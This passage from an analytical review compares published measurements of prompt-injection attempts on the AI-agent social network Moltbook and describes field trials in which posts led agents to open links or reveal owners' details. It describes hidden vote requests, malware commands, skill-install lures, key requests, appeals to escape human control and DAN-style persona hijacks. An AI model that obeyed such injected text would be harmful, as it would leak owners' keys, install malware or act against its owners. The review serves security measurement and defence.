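Agents on Moltbook also discuss security often. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to identify the subject in 13.6% of posts. The number of attempts among the 9,247 could therefore be much smaller, though attempts in other wordings or languages would add to the total.

The count covers only posts, and the collection has gaps. The collector fetched up to 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. This was enough in March and April, when the median day had about 20,000 posts. It was far too few on 9 February, and Gautam and colleagues estimate that they collected less than a tenth of that day's posts.

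The denominator also includes many posts that an agent might never read. Two communities for creating crypto tokens account for 19% of the posts, and 14% of all posts share a title with another post from the same account. If those two communities contained no injection attempts, the rate on the rest of the site would be 0.44%. That is a fairly small change, but rates can differ much more between smaller communities without this showing in a site-wide average.

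### Sorting posts with a language model

A language model can sort posts by their apparent purpose, which pattern matching cannot do. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a model to sort 228,684 posts published by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. The researchers first translated non-English posts into English. The model then labelled each post as harmless or put it in one of three harmful classes. A post that fitted more than one class went into the most severe.

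The model labelled 41,793 posts, or 18.28% of all posts, as harmful. Most of these (12.88% of all posts) were "manipulative", a class that covers false authority, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and hostility to humans. Another 3.7% were "toxic", a class that covers insults and harassment. A further 3,378, or 1.48%, were "malicious", which required explicit exploitation such as malware, credential theft, destructive commands or a scam. The remaining 0.22% did not receive a second label.

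Human reviewers read about 400 posts across the classes and revised the model's instructions where it performed poorly. They judged the labels reliable except for "manipulative", where they disagreed with the model most often and where 10a Labs expects an overcount. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts flagged as malicious. This makes the 1.48% figure the most carefully checked in any of the six studies, although 10a Labs does not report the rate of agreement or how many posts the expert rejected. The sorting model also read every injection attempt, so a post could in principle have influenced its own label.

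But a malicious post is not necessarily an injection attempt. The company grouped the malicious posts by similarity of meaning. The largest group, about 207 posts from two accounts, is a scam offering trading signals. The second, about 181 posts, also from two accounts, is misinformation about the collapse of civilisation, which doesn't seem to fit the definition of the class. The third is about 112 posts with links to cryptocurrency scams, from 112 different accounts. Some of these posts may be aimed at agents' owners and contain no instructions for an AI reader.

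The malicious class also seems to leave out most of the biggest injection campaign in the collection. On 31 January, two accounts, thehackerman and Hackerclaw, published 1,884 near-identical posts with a friendly greeting and a hidden request for upvotes and follows. These make up 0.82% of all the posts that 10a Labs collected. If the model had labelled them malicious, they would have formed a group about nine times the size of the trading scam. Either it labelled most of them manipulative, or somebody removed the duplicates before the grouping.

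The same two accounts, which the company thinks one person probably controlled, also published 5,295 copies of a slogan about trading upvotes and doing without humans, 4,999 of them within one minute. Together the two campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about 17% of everything labelled harmful if the model labelled them all harmful. A collector limited to 50 posts every two minutes would have missed nearly all of a burst like this, which probably explains why Riegler and Gautam saw only 60 injection posts from thehackerman.

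The flood may also explain a high figure in *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that harmful content reached 66.71% in the busiest hour of 31 January, and links the peak to intense discussion of identity and morality. If the flood happened in that hour, a single slogan would account for much of the harmful content.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) later used nearly the same definition of "malicious" and got a much higher rate. In *Form Without Function*, they labelled 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, and classed 7.2% as malicious and 27.6% as harmful in some way. They started from 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled. Software then converted every text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and gave it the label of the closest group of examples.

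This method labels items by resemblance, so a harmless post about tokens can get the same label as a scam about tokens. It labelled 48% of all items on economic topics malicious. Some of those must be real scams, since Moltbook has many, but such a high rate across a whole topic suggests that the software was partly detecting the topic itself. Ten accounts wrote about a fifth of the harmful items.

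An agent that read 50 random posts from the 10a Labs collection would have about a 52% chance of encountering at least one malicious post. At the 0.35% rate from Gautam and colleagues, the chance of encountering at least one flagged post would be about 16%. Neither chance would be negligible for an agent that checks the site several times a day, and the real chances depend heavily on which communities the agent reads.

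### Keane's counts on three platforms

*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), part of a master's project at the National College of Ireland, reports the highest rates described as prompt injection. Keane's first Moltbook collection, from February, had 47,735 posts and comments and a published injection rate of 18.85%. The second expanded it to 137,014 and had a published rate of 10.07%.

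The first rate doesn't match the counts Keane reports, because 4,209 injections among 47,735 items is 8.8%. A rate of 18.85% would require about 22,300 items, which matches neither the number of posts (15,200) nor the number of comments (32,535). The second rate is correct, since 13,799 of 137,014 is 10.07%.

Keane bases an argument on this difference. According to the paper, the rate fell by almost half because the first collection coincided with a burst from one account, moltshellbroker, which wrote 27% of the injections in that collection. With the corrected figure, the rate rose slightly, from 8.8% to 10.1%.

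The account's numbers are also puzzling. It wrote 1,137 injections in the first collection but only about 430 in the second, or 3.1% of the injections there. If the second collection contains the first, it should include at least 1,137 injections from this account. The campaigns of 31 January support Keane's sensible warning that one busy account can distort a short sample, but these two collections don't demonstrate it.

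The definition is also much wider than usual. Keane sorted the flagged items into seven categories using keywords, which were adjusted against a manual review of 500 items. He doesn't report how accurate the sorting was. In the first collection, 65% of the injections were attempts to give the reader a new identity. DAN, the name of a well-known jailbreak persona, appears 1,877 times. Agents on Moltbook constantly talk about their identities, and keyword matching can't separate an attempt to replace a reader's identity from a story or discussion about one.

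Another 17% were marketing, which would be an injection attempt only if it tried to redirect an AI reader. Direct commands to carry out a task, the category closest to the usual idea of prompt injection, came to 168 items, or 0.35% of the collection. Gautam and colleagues found the same rate, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two studies used different patterns and Keane included comments.

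Keane applied the same method to two other platforms for AI agents. It flagged roughly 125 of about 5,000 items on 4claw (2.51%) and roughly 50 of about 10,000 on Clawk (0.5%). Keane concludes that a platform's design is the main influence on how much injection it has, and attributes Clawk's low rate to its structured tool calls.

Three platforms are too few to show that, since they also differ in their users and moderation. Keane developed the categories from Moltbook data, so the keywords may fit Moltbook's wording best. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that Moltbook's rates apply to every site where agents post.

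### Any post that gives instructions

In February, Manik and Wang (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) contained what they call action-inducing language. The posts came from an early copy of the archive from Oslo. Manik and Wang were measuring how often agents tell one another to do things, not counting attacks.

Their detector is a list of words, including verbs often found in commands (such as "use" and "run"), expressions of obligation (such as "should" and "must"), and markers such as "how to". They divided the number of these words in each post by the post's length and counted any result above zero, so a single "should" was enough. The slug post in the gardening community would have counted for its sound advice about slugs, even without the sentence about turnips.

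The figure of 18.4% is surprisingly low given how common the words on the list are. Many posts on Moltbook are very short, which would lower the figure, and the full list may be stricter than the examples suggest. Manik and Wang say the score doesn't try to detect harmful intent, but the figure helps explain why injection attempts are hard to pick out on Moltbook. If nearly a fifth of posts contain the language of instructions, an instruction to readers doesn't look out of place there the way it would in the headers of a web page.

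Three of the published rates are almost the same, but they do not confirm one another. The 18.28% from 10a Labs covers harmful posts of every kind, the 18.4% from Manik and Wang covers posts that contain a word from a list, and the 18.85% from Keane is the result of an arithmetic error.

### What the posts asked for

Requests for votes and follows are the best documented. The 1,884 posts from Hackerclaw and thehackerman sought them, as did at least some of the comments with platform commands that Riegler and Gautam found. An agent needs only its Moltbook key to comply, and its owner would lose little. The main effect is on other agents, because an upvoted post rises in the feed and more of them read it.

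The posts that 10a Labs classed as malicious include more dangerous requests. Some tell the agent to run a command on its owner's computer, usually presented as a quick way to join a project or register for a community. The reviewers describe one such registration guide as malware that would steal keys and add the computer to a botnet, a network of machines under somebody else's control. Such instructions are extremely dangerous for an agent whose tools can run commands.

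Other posts contain requests for readers to install an add-on or change their own configuration. One was an invitation to help test a new skill. Accepting it would have placed a file from a stranger's server among the agent's existing skills. The damage could last, because the agent may load the file again long after the post has left the feed. Such an invitation looks normal on Moltbook, where every agent joined by installing a skill. A reviewer has to examine the skill itself to know whether the post is an attack.

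Requests for keys range from blunt to indirect. One post asks other agents for their secret keys. Another offers free access to an expensive Claude model through an unfamiliar server, whose operator could read everything the agent sent and alter the replies. Riegler and Gautam also list 580 posts that asked for credentials or access to accounts, again without explaining how they found them.

10a Labs classifies a demand for three upvotes as credential theft because the command uses the agent's Moltbook key, so this category overlaps with requests for votes. The command appears to go only to Moltbook, in which case the sender gains three votes but never gets the key.

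Many posts don't ask for a specific action. Zhang and colleagues describe social engineering that includes long appeals to agents to free themselves from human control and question their safety guidelines. These appeals are written to influence an AI reader, so they arguably count as injection attempts. But it is hard to define what obeying one would involve, since an agent that replies with a thoughtful comment about freedom hasn't really been hijacked.

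No study of agents' posts gives the share of injection attempts with each aim, as Khodayari and colleagues did for web pages. 10a Labs presents its types as notable examples, not a full classification. The mix of aims still seems to differ from that on ordinary websites, because none of the Moltbook studies describes protests against AI scrapers. Those who post on Moltbook want AI readers, and most of the requests that researchers describe would have the agent do something with its account, computer or keys.

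### The counts side by side

Four of the six studies used data from the Oslo collector, so their samples overlap and their results are not independent. 10a Labs and Keane collected their own data. In the table, counts marked "about" are calculated from published percentages, and the shares for Zhang and colleagues are out of all posts and comments.

| Study | Items counted | Out of | Share | What counted | Detector and checks |
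|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 506 | 19,802 posts | 2.6% | Embedded instructions meant to manipulate AI readers | Not described |
| Zhang and colleagues, all attacks | 15,915 | 483,065 posts and comments | 3.3% | Seven types of attack | Pattern matching, no reported check |
| Zhang and colleagues, platform commands | about 9,800 | 483,065 posts and comments | 2.0% | Embedded commands for Moltbook's interface | Pattern matching, no reported check |
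| Zhang and colleagues, prompt injection | about 590 | 483,065 posts and comments | 0.12% | Attacks labelled "prompt injection" | Pattern matching, no reported check |
| Gautam and colleagues | 9,247 | 2,615,098 posts | 0.35% | A match with any of 11 patterns | Pattern matching, accuracy not measured |
| 10a Labs, harmful | 41,793 | 228,684 posts | 18.28% | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | Language model, with about 400 posts reviewed across all classes |
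| 10a Labs, malicious | 3,378 | 228,684 posts | 1.48% | Technical exploitation and scams | Language model, then expert review |
| Keane, first Moltbook collection | 4,209 | 47,735 posts and comments | 8.8% (published as 18.85%) | Seven categories, including new identities and marketing | Keywords, adjusted on 500 items |
| Keane, second Moltbook collection | 13,799 | 137,014 posts and comments | 10.07% | The same seven categories | The same keywords |
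| Keane, 4claw | about 125 | about 5,000 items | 2.51% | The same seven categories | The same keywords |
| Keane, Clawk | about 50 | about 10,000 items | 0.5% | The same seven categories | The same keywords |
| Manik and Wang | 7,173 | 39,026 posts | 18.4% | Any word that suggests an instruction | Word list that ignores intent |

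## Why the counts disagree and what they can support

The highest published rate on Moltbook, 18.85%, is 54 times the lowest, 0.35%. The studies count different things, the highest figure comes from an arithmetic error, and few of the detectors have a known error rate, so most of that gap has little to do with how many injection attempts the site contains. The evidence is consistent with a long-run prevalence anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1.5%, and the rate was probably higher in the first few days.

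### What each study counts as an attack

Several studies counted malicious text, manipulation or action-inducing language instead of injection attempts. Malicious text is meant to harm somebody, possibly a human. Manipulation is pressure or deceit, and it may target a reader's opinions without requesting any action. Action-inducing language is any wording that tells the reader to do something. These categories overlap, but a count of one can't be used as a count of another, as some invented posts show.

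| Post | Injection attempt | Malicious | Manipulative | Action-inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tip that gardeners should water in the morning | No | No | No | Yes |
| A hidden request for AI readers to comment "turnip" | Yes | No | Arguably | Yes |
| A fake investment offer aimed at agents' owners | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An essay urging agents to distrust their owners | Arguably | No | Yes | Sometimes |
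| A hidden request for the reader's secret key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two studies applied both a wide and a narrow definition to the same material, which shows how much the definition affects the count. 10a Labs labelled 18.28% of posts harmful but only 1.48% malicious, a twelvefold difference. Zhang and colleagues found the seven attack types they searched for in 3.3% of posts and comments, but labelled only 0.12% "prompt injection", a 27-fold difference. Differences in definition could therefore account for much of the 54-fold range, even if every detector worked perfectly.

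### Keane's corrected figures

Keane's figure of 18.85% should be 8.8%, so the rate rose slightly to 10.07% instead of falling. He attributed the difference to one account, moltshellbroker, but excluding it makes the rise larger, from 6.6% in the first collection to 9.8% in the second.

Both rates are probably far too high. In *The Substring Trap*, Keane corrects a third figure, 9.87% of 207,391 items, which he had published in March. His scanner searched for 56 keywords and counted them even inside longer words, so the jailbreak name DAN matched "redundant" and "dangerous". DAN alone produced 7,706 matches, and Keane says none was an attack. After he made the scanner match whole words, and some keywords only in capitals, the rate fell to 1.48%.

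The correction lists 10,176 false positives, but a fall from 9.87% to 1.48% would require about 17,400. Still, matching "DAN" inside "dance" clearly inflates a count, and the 8.8% and 10.07% rates also come from keyword searches in which DAN accounted for a large share of the matches. If the bug inflated the 10.07% rate by the same factor as the 9.87% rate, the corrected rate would be about 1.5%.

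Even the 1.48% includes items that merely use the same words as an attacker. Only 0.083% of the items, or about 170, contain phrases that Keane considers strong evidence. He calls the two figures upper and lower bounds, but both would miss attempts worded differently, and nobody has checked a sample by hand. 10a Labs also reports 1.48%, but the match is a coincidence because its figure counts scams and malware.

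### A few accounts and a few days

One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the 506 posts that Riegler and Gautam flagged in January. Without that account, the rate falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. This drop is larger than the standard margin of error for a sample of this size, about 0.2 percentage points either way. The standard calculation assumes that posts are independent, which is false when one account publishes the same post 60 times.

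The sample could also easily have included more of the same campaign. If it had contained all 1,884 near-identical posts that 10a Labs found from thehackerman and its companion account, instead of 60, the rate would have been nearly 11%. One person, probably, could therefore have moved the published figure anywhere between 2.3% and 11%, depending on when the sample was collected.

Prolific accounts affect the total number of posts as well as the number of attempts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts from 34,905 authors over the first 12 days, and found that some authors had posted up to about 5,000 times. In the eleven-week archive, the median account posted four times and the busiest 14,165 times. When accounts post many harmless token advertisements, injection attempts make up a smaller share of all posts, even though the number of attempts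 is unchanged.

Counting accounts instead of posts would limit the effect of any one flood of posts, but one person can run many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found signs of shared control, such as numbered names or identical text, in 13.7% of accounts. In the largest case, the same token message appeared 2,411 times under 136 account names.

The counts also depend on when the posts were written. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of content they classed as attacks peaked at 20% on the second day and then settled at around 4%. The site still had only 149 agents on 30 January, so a handful of posts could have produced that peak. The Oslo researchers also describe a shift from early experiments and manipulation towards spam and cryptocurrency.

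The two counts may have used different patterns, so the difference between the January rate of 2.6% and the eleven-week rate of 0.35% may not be a sevenfold decline. The inclusion of a quieter period alone doesn't explain the lower rate either. Gautam and colleagues give a single rate for all 78 days, and removing the first three days would lower it only to about 0.34%, even if the posts they flagged include all 506 from January.

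Missing posts add more uncertainty. The Oslo collector captured under 10% of the 371,085 posts from 9 February. The eleven-week rate would be about 0.31% if the missing posts contained no attempts, and about 0.61% if 2.6% of them matched the patterns, as in the January count.

Other collections have larger gaps. *The Moltbook Files* lists a separate crawl with 760,000 posts up to 9 February, but 10a Labs had only 228,684 up to 13 February. It therefore had at most 30% of the posts from those weeks, and its 18.28% figure applies to the whole site only if the posts it collected were typical.

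### How detector errors change the rate

Doctors face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The test's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everything else that it does not flag. The false-positive rate, as used here, is one minus the specificity, or the share of harmless posts that the detector flags by mistake.

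The posts that a detector flags are a mixture of real attempts and mistakes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35% of posts but did not measure the specificity or sensitivity of their patterns. If, for illustration, the specificity were 99.8% and the sensitivity 60%, the true prevalence would be 0.0015 divided by 0.598, or about 0.25%. That is fairly close to the published rate only because two large errors nearly cancel out. About 57% of the flagged posts would be harmless, and the patterns would miss 40% of the real attempts.

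The result changes a lot under other assumptions that are just as reasonable.

| Specificity | True prevalence if sensitivity is 30% | If 60% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.17% | 0.58% | 0.39% |
| 99.9% | 0.84% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| 99.8% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| 99.65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a false-positive rate of 0.35%, or one harmless post in 286, would account for every flag in the archive. Researchers have described real attempts, so the true prevalence isn't zero. But a detector can be right about more than 99.6% of harmless posts and still produce a count made up almost entirely of mistakes. Agents on Moltbook often discuss security and share commands for the site's interface, so false positives on this scale are quite possible.

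The bug in Keane's scanner gave it a false-positive rate of at least 8%. Khodayari and colleagues matched only 20,350 of 1.2 billion web pages, so their false-positive rate was almost zero, but 57% of their matches in the crawl were still mistakes. When real attempts are this rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false matches than real ones, so somebody has to read the matches.

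Checking the flagged posts takes little work. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that 86.1% of the items its detector flagged in a test were real injections, a figure known as precision. The detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés (1.03%) as containing hidden injections. If its precision was the same across the full collection, it correctly flagged about 0.89% of the résumés. The study calls its estimate a conservative lower bound.

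Researchers could check the Moltbook archive in a similar way. Reading 400 randomly chosen flagged posts would give the precision to within about five percentage points. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires finding the attempts the patterns missed. If 0.2% of unflagged posts were attempts, a reviewer would expect to find two in every 1,000 read.

### From prevalence to exposure

An agent's owner may care less about the share of posts that contain an injection attempt than about the chance that the agent reads one. If a share p of posts contain an attempt and the agent reads n posts picked at random, the chance that it reads at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The term (1 − p) is the chance that a single post contains no attempt, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that none of the n posts do.

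An agent that reads 25 posts has about an 8% chance of meeting at least one injection attempt if the prevalence is 0.35%, 48% if it is 2.6%, and 93% if it is 10.07%. Keane's own correction makes the 10.07% rate hard to believe. At the corrected rate of 1.48%, the chance is 31%, and at 0.083% it is only 2%. Depending on the true prevalence, an agent that reads 25 posts a day would meet an attempt several times a week or less than once a month.

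The formula also assumes that attempts are scattered evenly, and they aren't. Suppose that 2.6% of posts are attempts, but that posts come in blocks of 25 that are either all attempts or none, and that an agent reads one block. Its chance of reading any attempts is then 2.6%, not 48%, but if it reads any, it reads 25. On average it reads 0.65 attempts either way. Real campaigns are somewhere between these extremes, and an agent that checked the newest posts during the flood of 31 January could have read dozens of copies of one request.

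Because feeds rank posts, the share of posts containing injections can also differ from how often agents encounter them. Zenity Labs found that some posts stayed in top positions in Moltbook's "Hot" feed for more than 17 days. An agent that read the feed every 30 minutes could see the same post more than 800 times. If one of those posts contained an injection attempt, nearly every agent using the feed would be exposed to it. If none did, those agents could be safer than the site-wide prevalence suggests.

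### Comparing Moltbook with the web

Moltbook's flagged rate, 0.35% of posts, is about 440 times the web's rate of 8 pages per million, but reviewers had removed false positives only from the web figure. Before that review, the web search had matched 17 pages per million, and Moltbook's rate is about 210 times that. If Moltbook's true prevalence were as low as 0.083%, it would still be about 100 times the web's checked rate. An agent reading random Moltbook posts therefore probably meets more injection attempts than one reading random pages from the crawl.

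The size of the gap is much less certain. A post and a web page are different units, and a single page may hold hundreds of comments. The two searches also use different patterns. The Moltbook search flags commands for the site's own interface, which have no equivalent in the web search. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, so the comparison is mainly between a social network and other kinds of sites.

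A better comparison would be with text that people post on other people's sites. In the crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found injection attempts on only 127 pages, across 81 hosts, in user contributions such as comments. They don't report how many of the crawled pages had user contributions, so a rate can't be calculated. A fair test would run the same detector on Moltbook and a forum such as Reddit, but none of these studies did that.

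The comparison also can't show that AI authors are more inclined to attack than human ones. Human job applicants wrote or at least submitted the résumés, and about 1% of those had hidden injections, compared with the 0.35% flagged on Moltbook. People who submit résumés and agents that post on Moltbook both expect an AI to read their text and may gain something if it obeys, whereas most web pages are written for people. That seems to explain high rates better than anything about the authors does.

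### Who writes the posts

Riegler, who helped write the first count, thinks humans were behind the worst accounts. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, he says thehackerman and the account named after Hitler "were instructed to have this behaviour", but he doesn't explain how he knows. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined Moltbook posing as a bot and found it difficult to tell real bots from humans pretending to be bots.

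The most detailed evidence is still Li's analysis of posting times. A longer version covers fourteen days and 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, a minimum that excludes 82% of authors. It classifies 54.8% of the included accounts as human-influenced, up from 36.8% in the earlier figures, and 15.3% as autonomous, down from 26.5%.

Li's main check on the method uses a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% seems to come from the earlier analysis, and the gap is much smaller with the newer figure of 54.8%. Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next three days to scheduled agents coming back before human operators did, which contradicts the claim that human-influenced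 accounts returned first.

The shutdown may have made scheduled agents look human-influenced. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days on either side of a 44-hour gap would have a ratio of about 1.3, well above Li's threshold of 1.0 for human influence, unless the calculation left out the gap. In the last few days of the study, with no shutdown, 39.3% of accounts counted as autonomous. Li's evidence that humans prompted many posts is reasonable, but the 54.8% figure is too unreliable to treat as a measurement.

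The time of day when agents post doesn't settle whether they run automatically, either. Zhang and colleagues found that posting peaked during North American and European business hours and concluded that people run most agents interactively. Gautam and colleagues used a longer run of data from the same collector and found that posts were spread almost evenly across the day, with between 3.45% and 5.34% in each hour. They took this as a sign of automation. Scheduled agents could produce both patterns, since some people switch their computers off at night.

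Humans can also shape posts without dictating them. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, including topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The resemblance persisted among agents with no public description, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. But an owner could leave the public description blank and still put detailed instructions in private configuration files. Posts that an owner dictated would also resemble the owner.

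10a Labs also stresses those files, in which owners set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and describes agents as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. But it argues that its findings don't depend on who writes the posts, because a malicious instruction is just as dangerous to a reader whether it comes from an autonomous agent or a human. George Chalhoub of University College London took a similar view in Fortune (2026). He called the agents' conversations "mostly performative" and partly faked, but still a live demonstration of risks that security researchers had warned about.

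That argument is right about the danger to an individual reader, but authorship matters much more for claims about how agents behave. If people wrote most of the injection attempts, the counts are weak evidence of whether agents attack one another unprompted. The counts also can't show whether injections spread by themselves, because none of the studies separates attempts planted by a person from those an agent repeated after obeying them.

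Who writes the posts also affects which remedies would work. Three of the four highest-scoring attack posts that Zhang and colleagues list came from accounts that one person probably controlled, according to Li. Those three accounts and a fourth wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data up to 5 February, nearly all of them on one day. If a few people produce this much of the activity, limiting how fast each owner's accounts can post might stop more injection attempts than a better detector would.

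## Trials and observations of live agents

Zenity Labs published posts on Moltbook that got other people's agents to open a link, and recorded visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses within a week. The trial is the best evidence that posts on the site affect what strangers' agents do. It doesn't give a compliance rate, because the number of agents that read the posts is unknown. Opening a link is also much less serious than handing over a key. Tenable asked agents to do more in a smaller trial and had little success. The remaining evidence is replies and votes, which show little about what an agent did.

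### Zenity's link campaign

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, published in February 2026, describes a trial in which Stav Cohen and João Donato tried to find out how many agents were really active on Moltbook, where the agents were running, and whether posts could direct them. Their posts linked to a harmless page they controlled, which recorded each visitor's connection details, including the IP address.

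In under a week, the page logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had 468 of the addresses, and Germany came second with 72. A Zenity product page gives lower figures for the same campaign (over 900 addresses and 1,400 requests), possibly from an earlier count.

Zenity Labs counts each IP address as one agent. This is only roughly right, because agents on the same home network can share an address and an agent on a laptop can use several as it moves between networks. Zenity Labs says it recorded only requests from agents, but it doesn't explain how it identified them. Anyone can read Moltbook in a browser, so some of the visitors may have been people.

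Zenity Labs tested its own agents and found that they largely ignored crude prompt injections but often responded to posts written as narratives. If other people's agents behave the same way, pattern matching may be best at detecting the injections that are least likely to work.

The researchers also saw other accounts publish variations of their posts, and they give three examples. This could be an early sign of posts spreading from agent to agent, but a person could also have told an agent to copy a post that was doing well. The researchers don't say whether the copies kept the link.

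### What a visit shows

Any agent that visited the page had read a stranger's post and, as a result, contacted an address the stranger chose. But this may not have been against the owner's wishes. Suppose the slug post in Ines's gardening community had linked to an article on slug traps. If her agent opened the article, it would be doing roughly what she set it up to do, which is to read posts and follow up the interesting ones. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* says in its headline that the researchers "hijacked" the network, but that word is too strong for agents opening links.

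Opening a link carries some risk, because the linked page's text enters the agent's context and gives the page's author another chance to influence the agent. The model can still refuse to follow instructions in that text, and a request for a secret key is much easier to recognise as suspicious than a link to an article. Zenity Labs argues that an attacker could have used the same method to deliver far more harmful instructions. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test any such instructions, so the trial can't show how many agents would have followed them.

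Calculating a compliance rate would also have required knowing how many agents read the posts. Assuming each address was one agent, half of the readers followed a link if 2,000 agents read at least one of the posts. The share was about 7% if there were 15,000 readers, roughly the daily number of active agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues found in early February. It was 0.6% if there were 175,886, the number of agents that posted during Moltbook's first eleven weeks.

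The way the feed worked makes the number of readers hard to guess. A new post stayed in the list of newest posts for only about five to ten minutes, so an agent that checked the list every half hour had between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of seeing a given post there. But the researchers published many posts, so an agent that missed one could easily have seen another. They did not say how many they published.

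An agent could read ten of the posts and follow only one link, so even the share of agents that followed a link would not be the compliance rate.

Researchers can avoid this problem by running their own agents on the live site. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Each agent had instructions to fetch the 25 newest posts per session, for about 130,000 readings in total. If 0.35% of those posts matched the patterns that Gautam and colleagues used, the agents read flagged posts about 455 times. Wilson and colleagues were studying personality and writing style, so they didn't measure how the agents responded to injections. A similar study that logged every post and action could measure a compliance rate without involving anyone else's agent.

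### Tenable's smaller trial

Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes a less systematic trial. A researcher registered a few accounts and posted from them as if they belonged to agents. The first post got no replies. The second immediately got three, all spam. One invited the reader to install something to join a church, another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet, and the third suggested running a command to look at a marketplace. A real agent that posted the same message would have received several possible injection attempts.

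The researcher then invited agents to answer four friendly questions, including two about their owners. Many of the replies were again spam, but some seemed genuine, and a few included owners' names or details of the owners' lives, such as cameras in a chicken coop. If agents wrote these replies, they gave a stranger personal information because he or she asked for it in a post. The information was fairly harmless, but the replies are clearer evidence of compliance than a visit to a link, since they contain the requested information.

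More intrusive requests mostly failed. The researcher tried to get agents to share details of their computers and to run a command, and obtained some information but reports "minimal success". Tenable gives no numbers and doesn't say whether any agent ran the command. The researcher saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk.

Zenity Labs had more success than Tenable, perhaps because agents are more willing to open a link than to run a command. But the trials also differed in other ways. Zenity Labs tested its posts beforehand and automated its posting across multiple accounts, so it probably reached far more readers. Tenable may also have missed some successes if it relied on replies, because an agent can run a command without replying.

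### What replies reveal

Zhang and colleagues categorised accounts' replies to the posts they had classed as attacks. They labelled 4.9% of the replies compliant and 7.5% defensive, meaning the reply contained a warning or report. Another 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy, and the remaining 70.6% fell into none of these groups.

The 4.9% is a share of replies, so it excludes agents that read an attack post but didn't reply. Some of those agents will have ignored the post, and others may have obeyed it. A compliant reply also doesn't prove that the agent acted, because a model can write that it has installed a skill without having requested the installation. Checking this would require the owner's logs.

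A reply is good evidence that an agent obeyed a post only when the post asks for that reply, as the hidden request for a set word did. The number of comments containing the word would have given a minimum for how many agents obeyed, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

Many replies may not have come from agents that had considered the post. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no check to distinguish AI agents from simple scripts, according to Fortune. A script that posts a fixed comment can't obey an injected instruction. In the data Zhang and colleagues used, half of all posts that received a comment got the first one within 16 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to check whether comments supported, disagreed with or rephrased the posts above them, and found none of these in 64.6% of cases.

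The attackers may also have written some of the replies themselves, since three of the accounts that published the highest-scoring attack posts were among the most active commenters. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of those accounts' comments were under attack posts.

They interpret the philosophical replies as a weakness, arguing that training that makes agents thoughtful also makes them easier to manipulate. This is possible, but an agent can discuss an argument without being persuaded by it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' posts became more similar to a post after they commented on it. They compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before the comment with up to 20 from after it, and on average found no more change than for randomly chosen posts.

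That result suggests that most conversations on Moltbook have little effect on agents' later posts, but it doesn't show that agents are safe from injection. Li and colleagues measured the subject and wording of those posts, so they would not have noticed an agent sending a file to a stranger. The average could also hide a few strongly influenced agents.

### Warnings from other agents

In a sample of 5,712 comments, Manik and Wang found that replies warning against or discouraging something were more common under posts with action-inducing language than under other posts. Endorsements were slightly less common under the action-inducing posts, and insults were rare under both kinds. They interpret this pattern as agents regulating one another without human oversight.

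The evidence for that is weak. Manik and Wang identified warnings by looking for words such as "unsafe" and "risky". If a post says that agents should check skills before installing them, and a reply agrees that unknown skills are risky, the post counts as action-inducing and the reply as a warning. Posts about security probably contain more instructions and attract more of these words, which could produce the same pattern even if no agent challenged another. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they didn't know whether any agent carried out the instructions.

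Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* gives more convincing individual examples. One account had published injected text meant to make agents transfer cryptocurrency, and other accounts explained the attack in the comments and warned agents not to process the text. If agents wrote those warnings unprompted, some of the models on Moltbook were able to recognise an attack. The warnings would help only agents that read the comments before acting. Zenity Labs had not verified whether any of the attacks succeeded.

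### Why scores and comment counts mislead

In the data from Zhang and colleagues, attack posts had much higher scores than other posts and about twice as many comments (8.0 against 3.8). They conclude that Moltbook rewards attacks and that social engineering is more effective than technical methods. Both conclusions depend heavily on scores that someone seems to have inflated.

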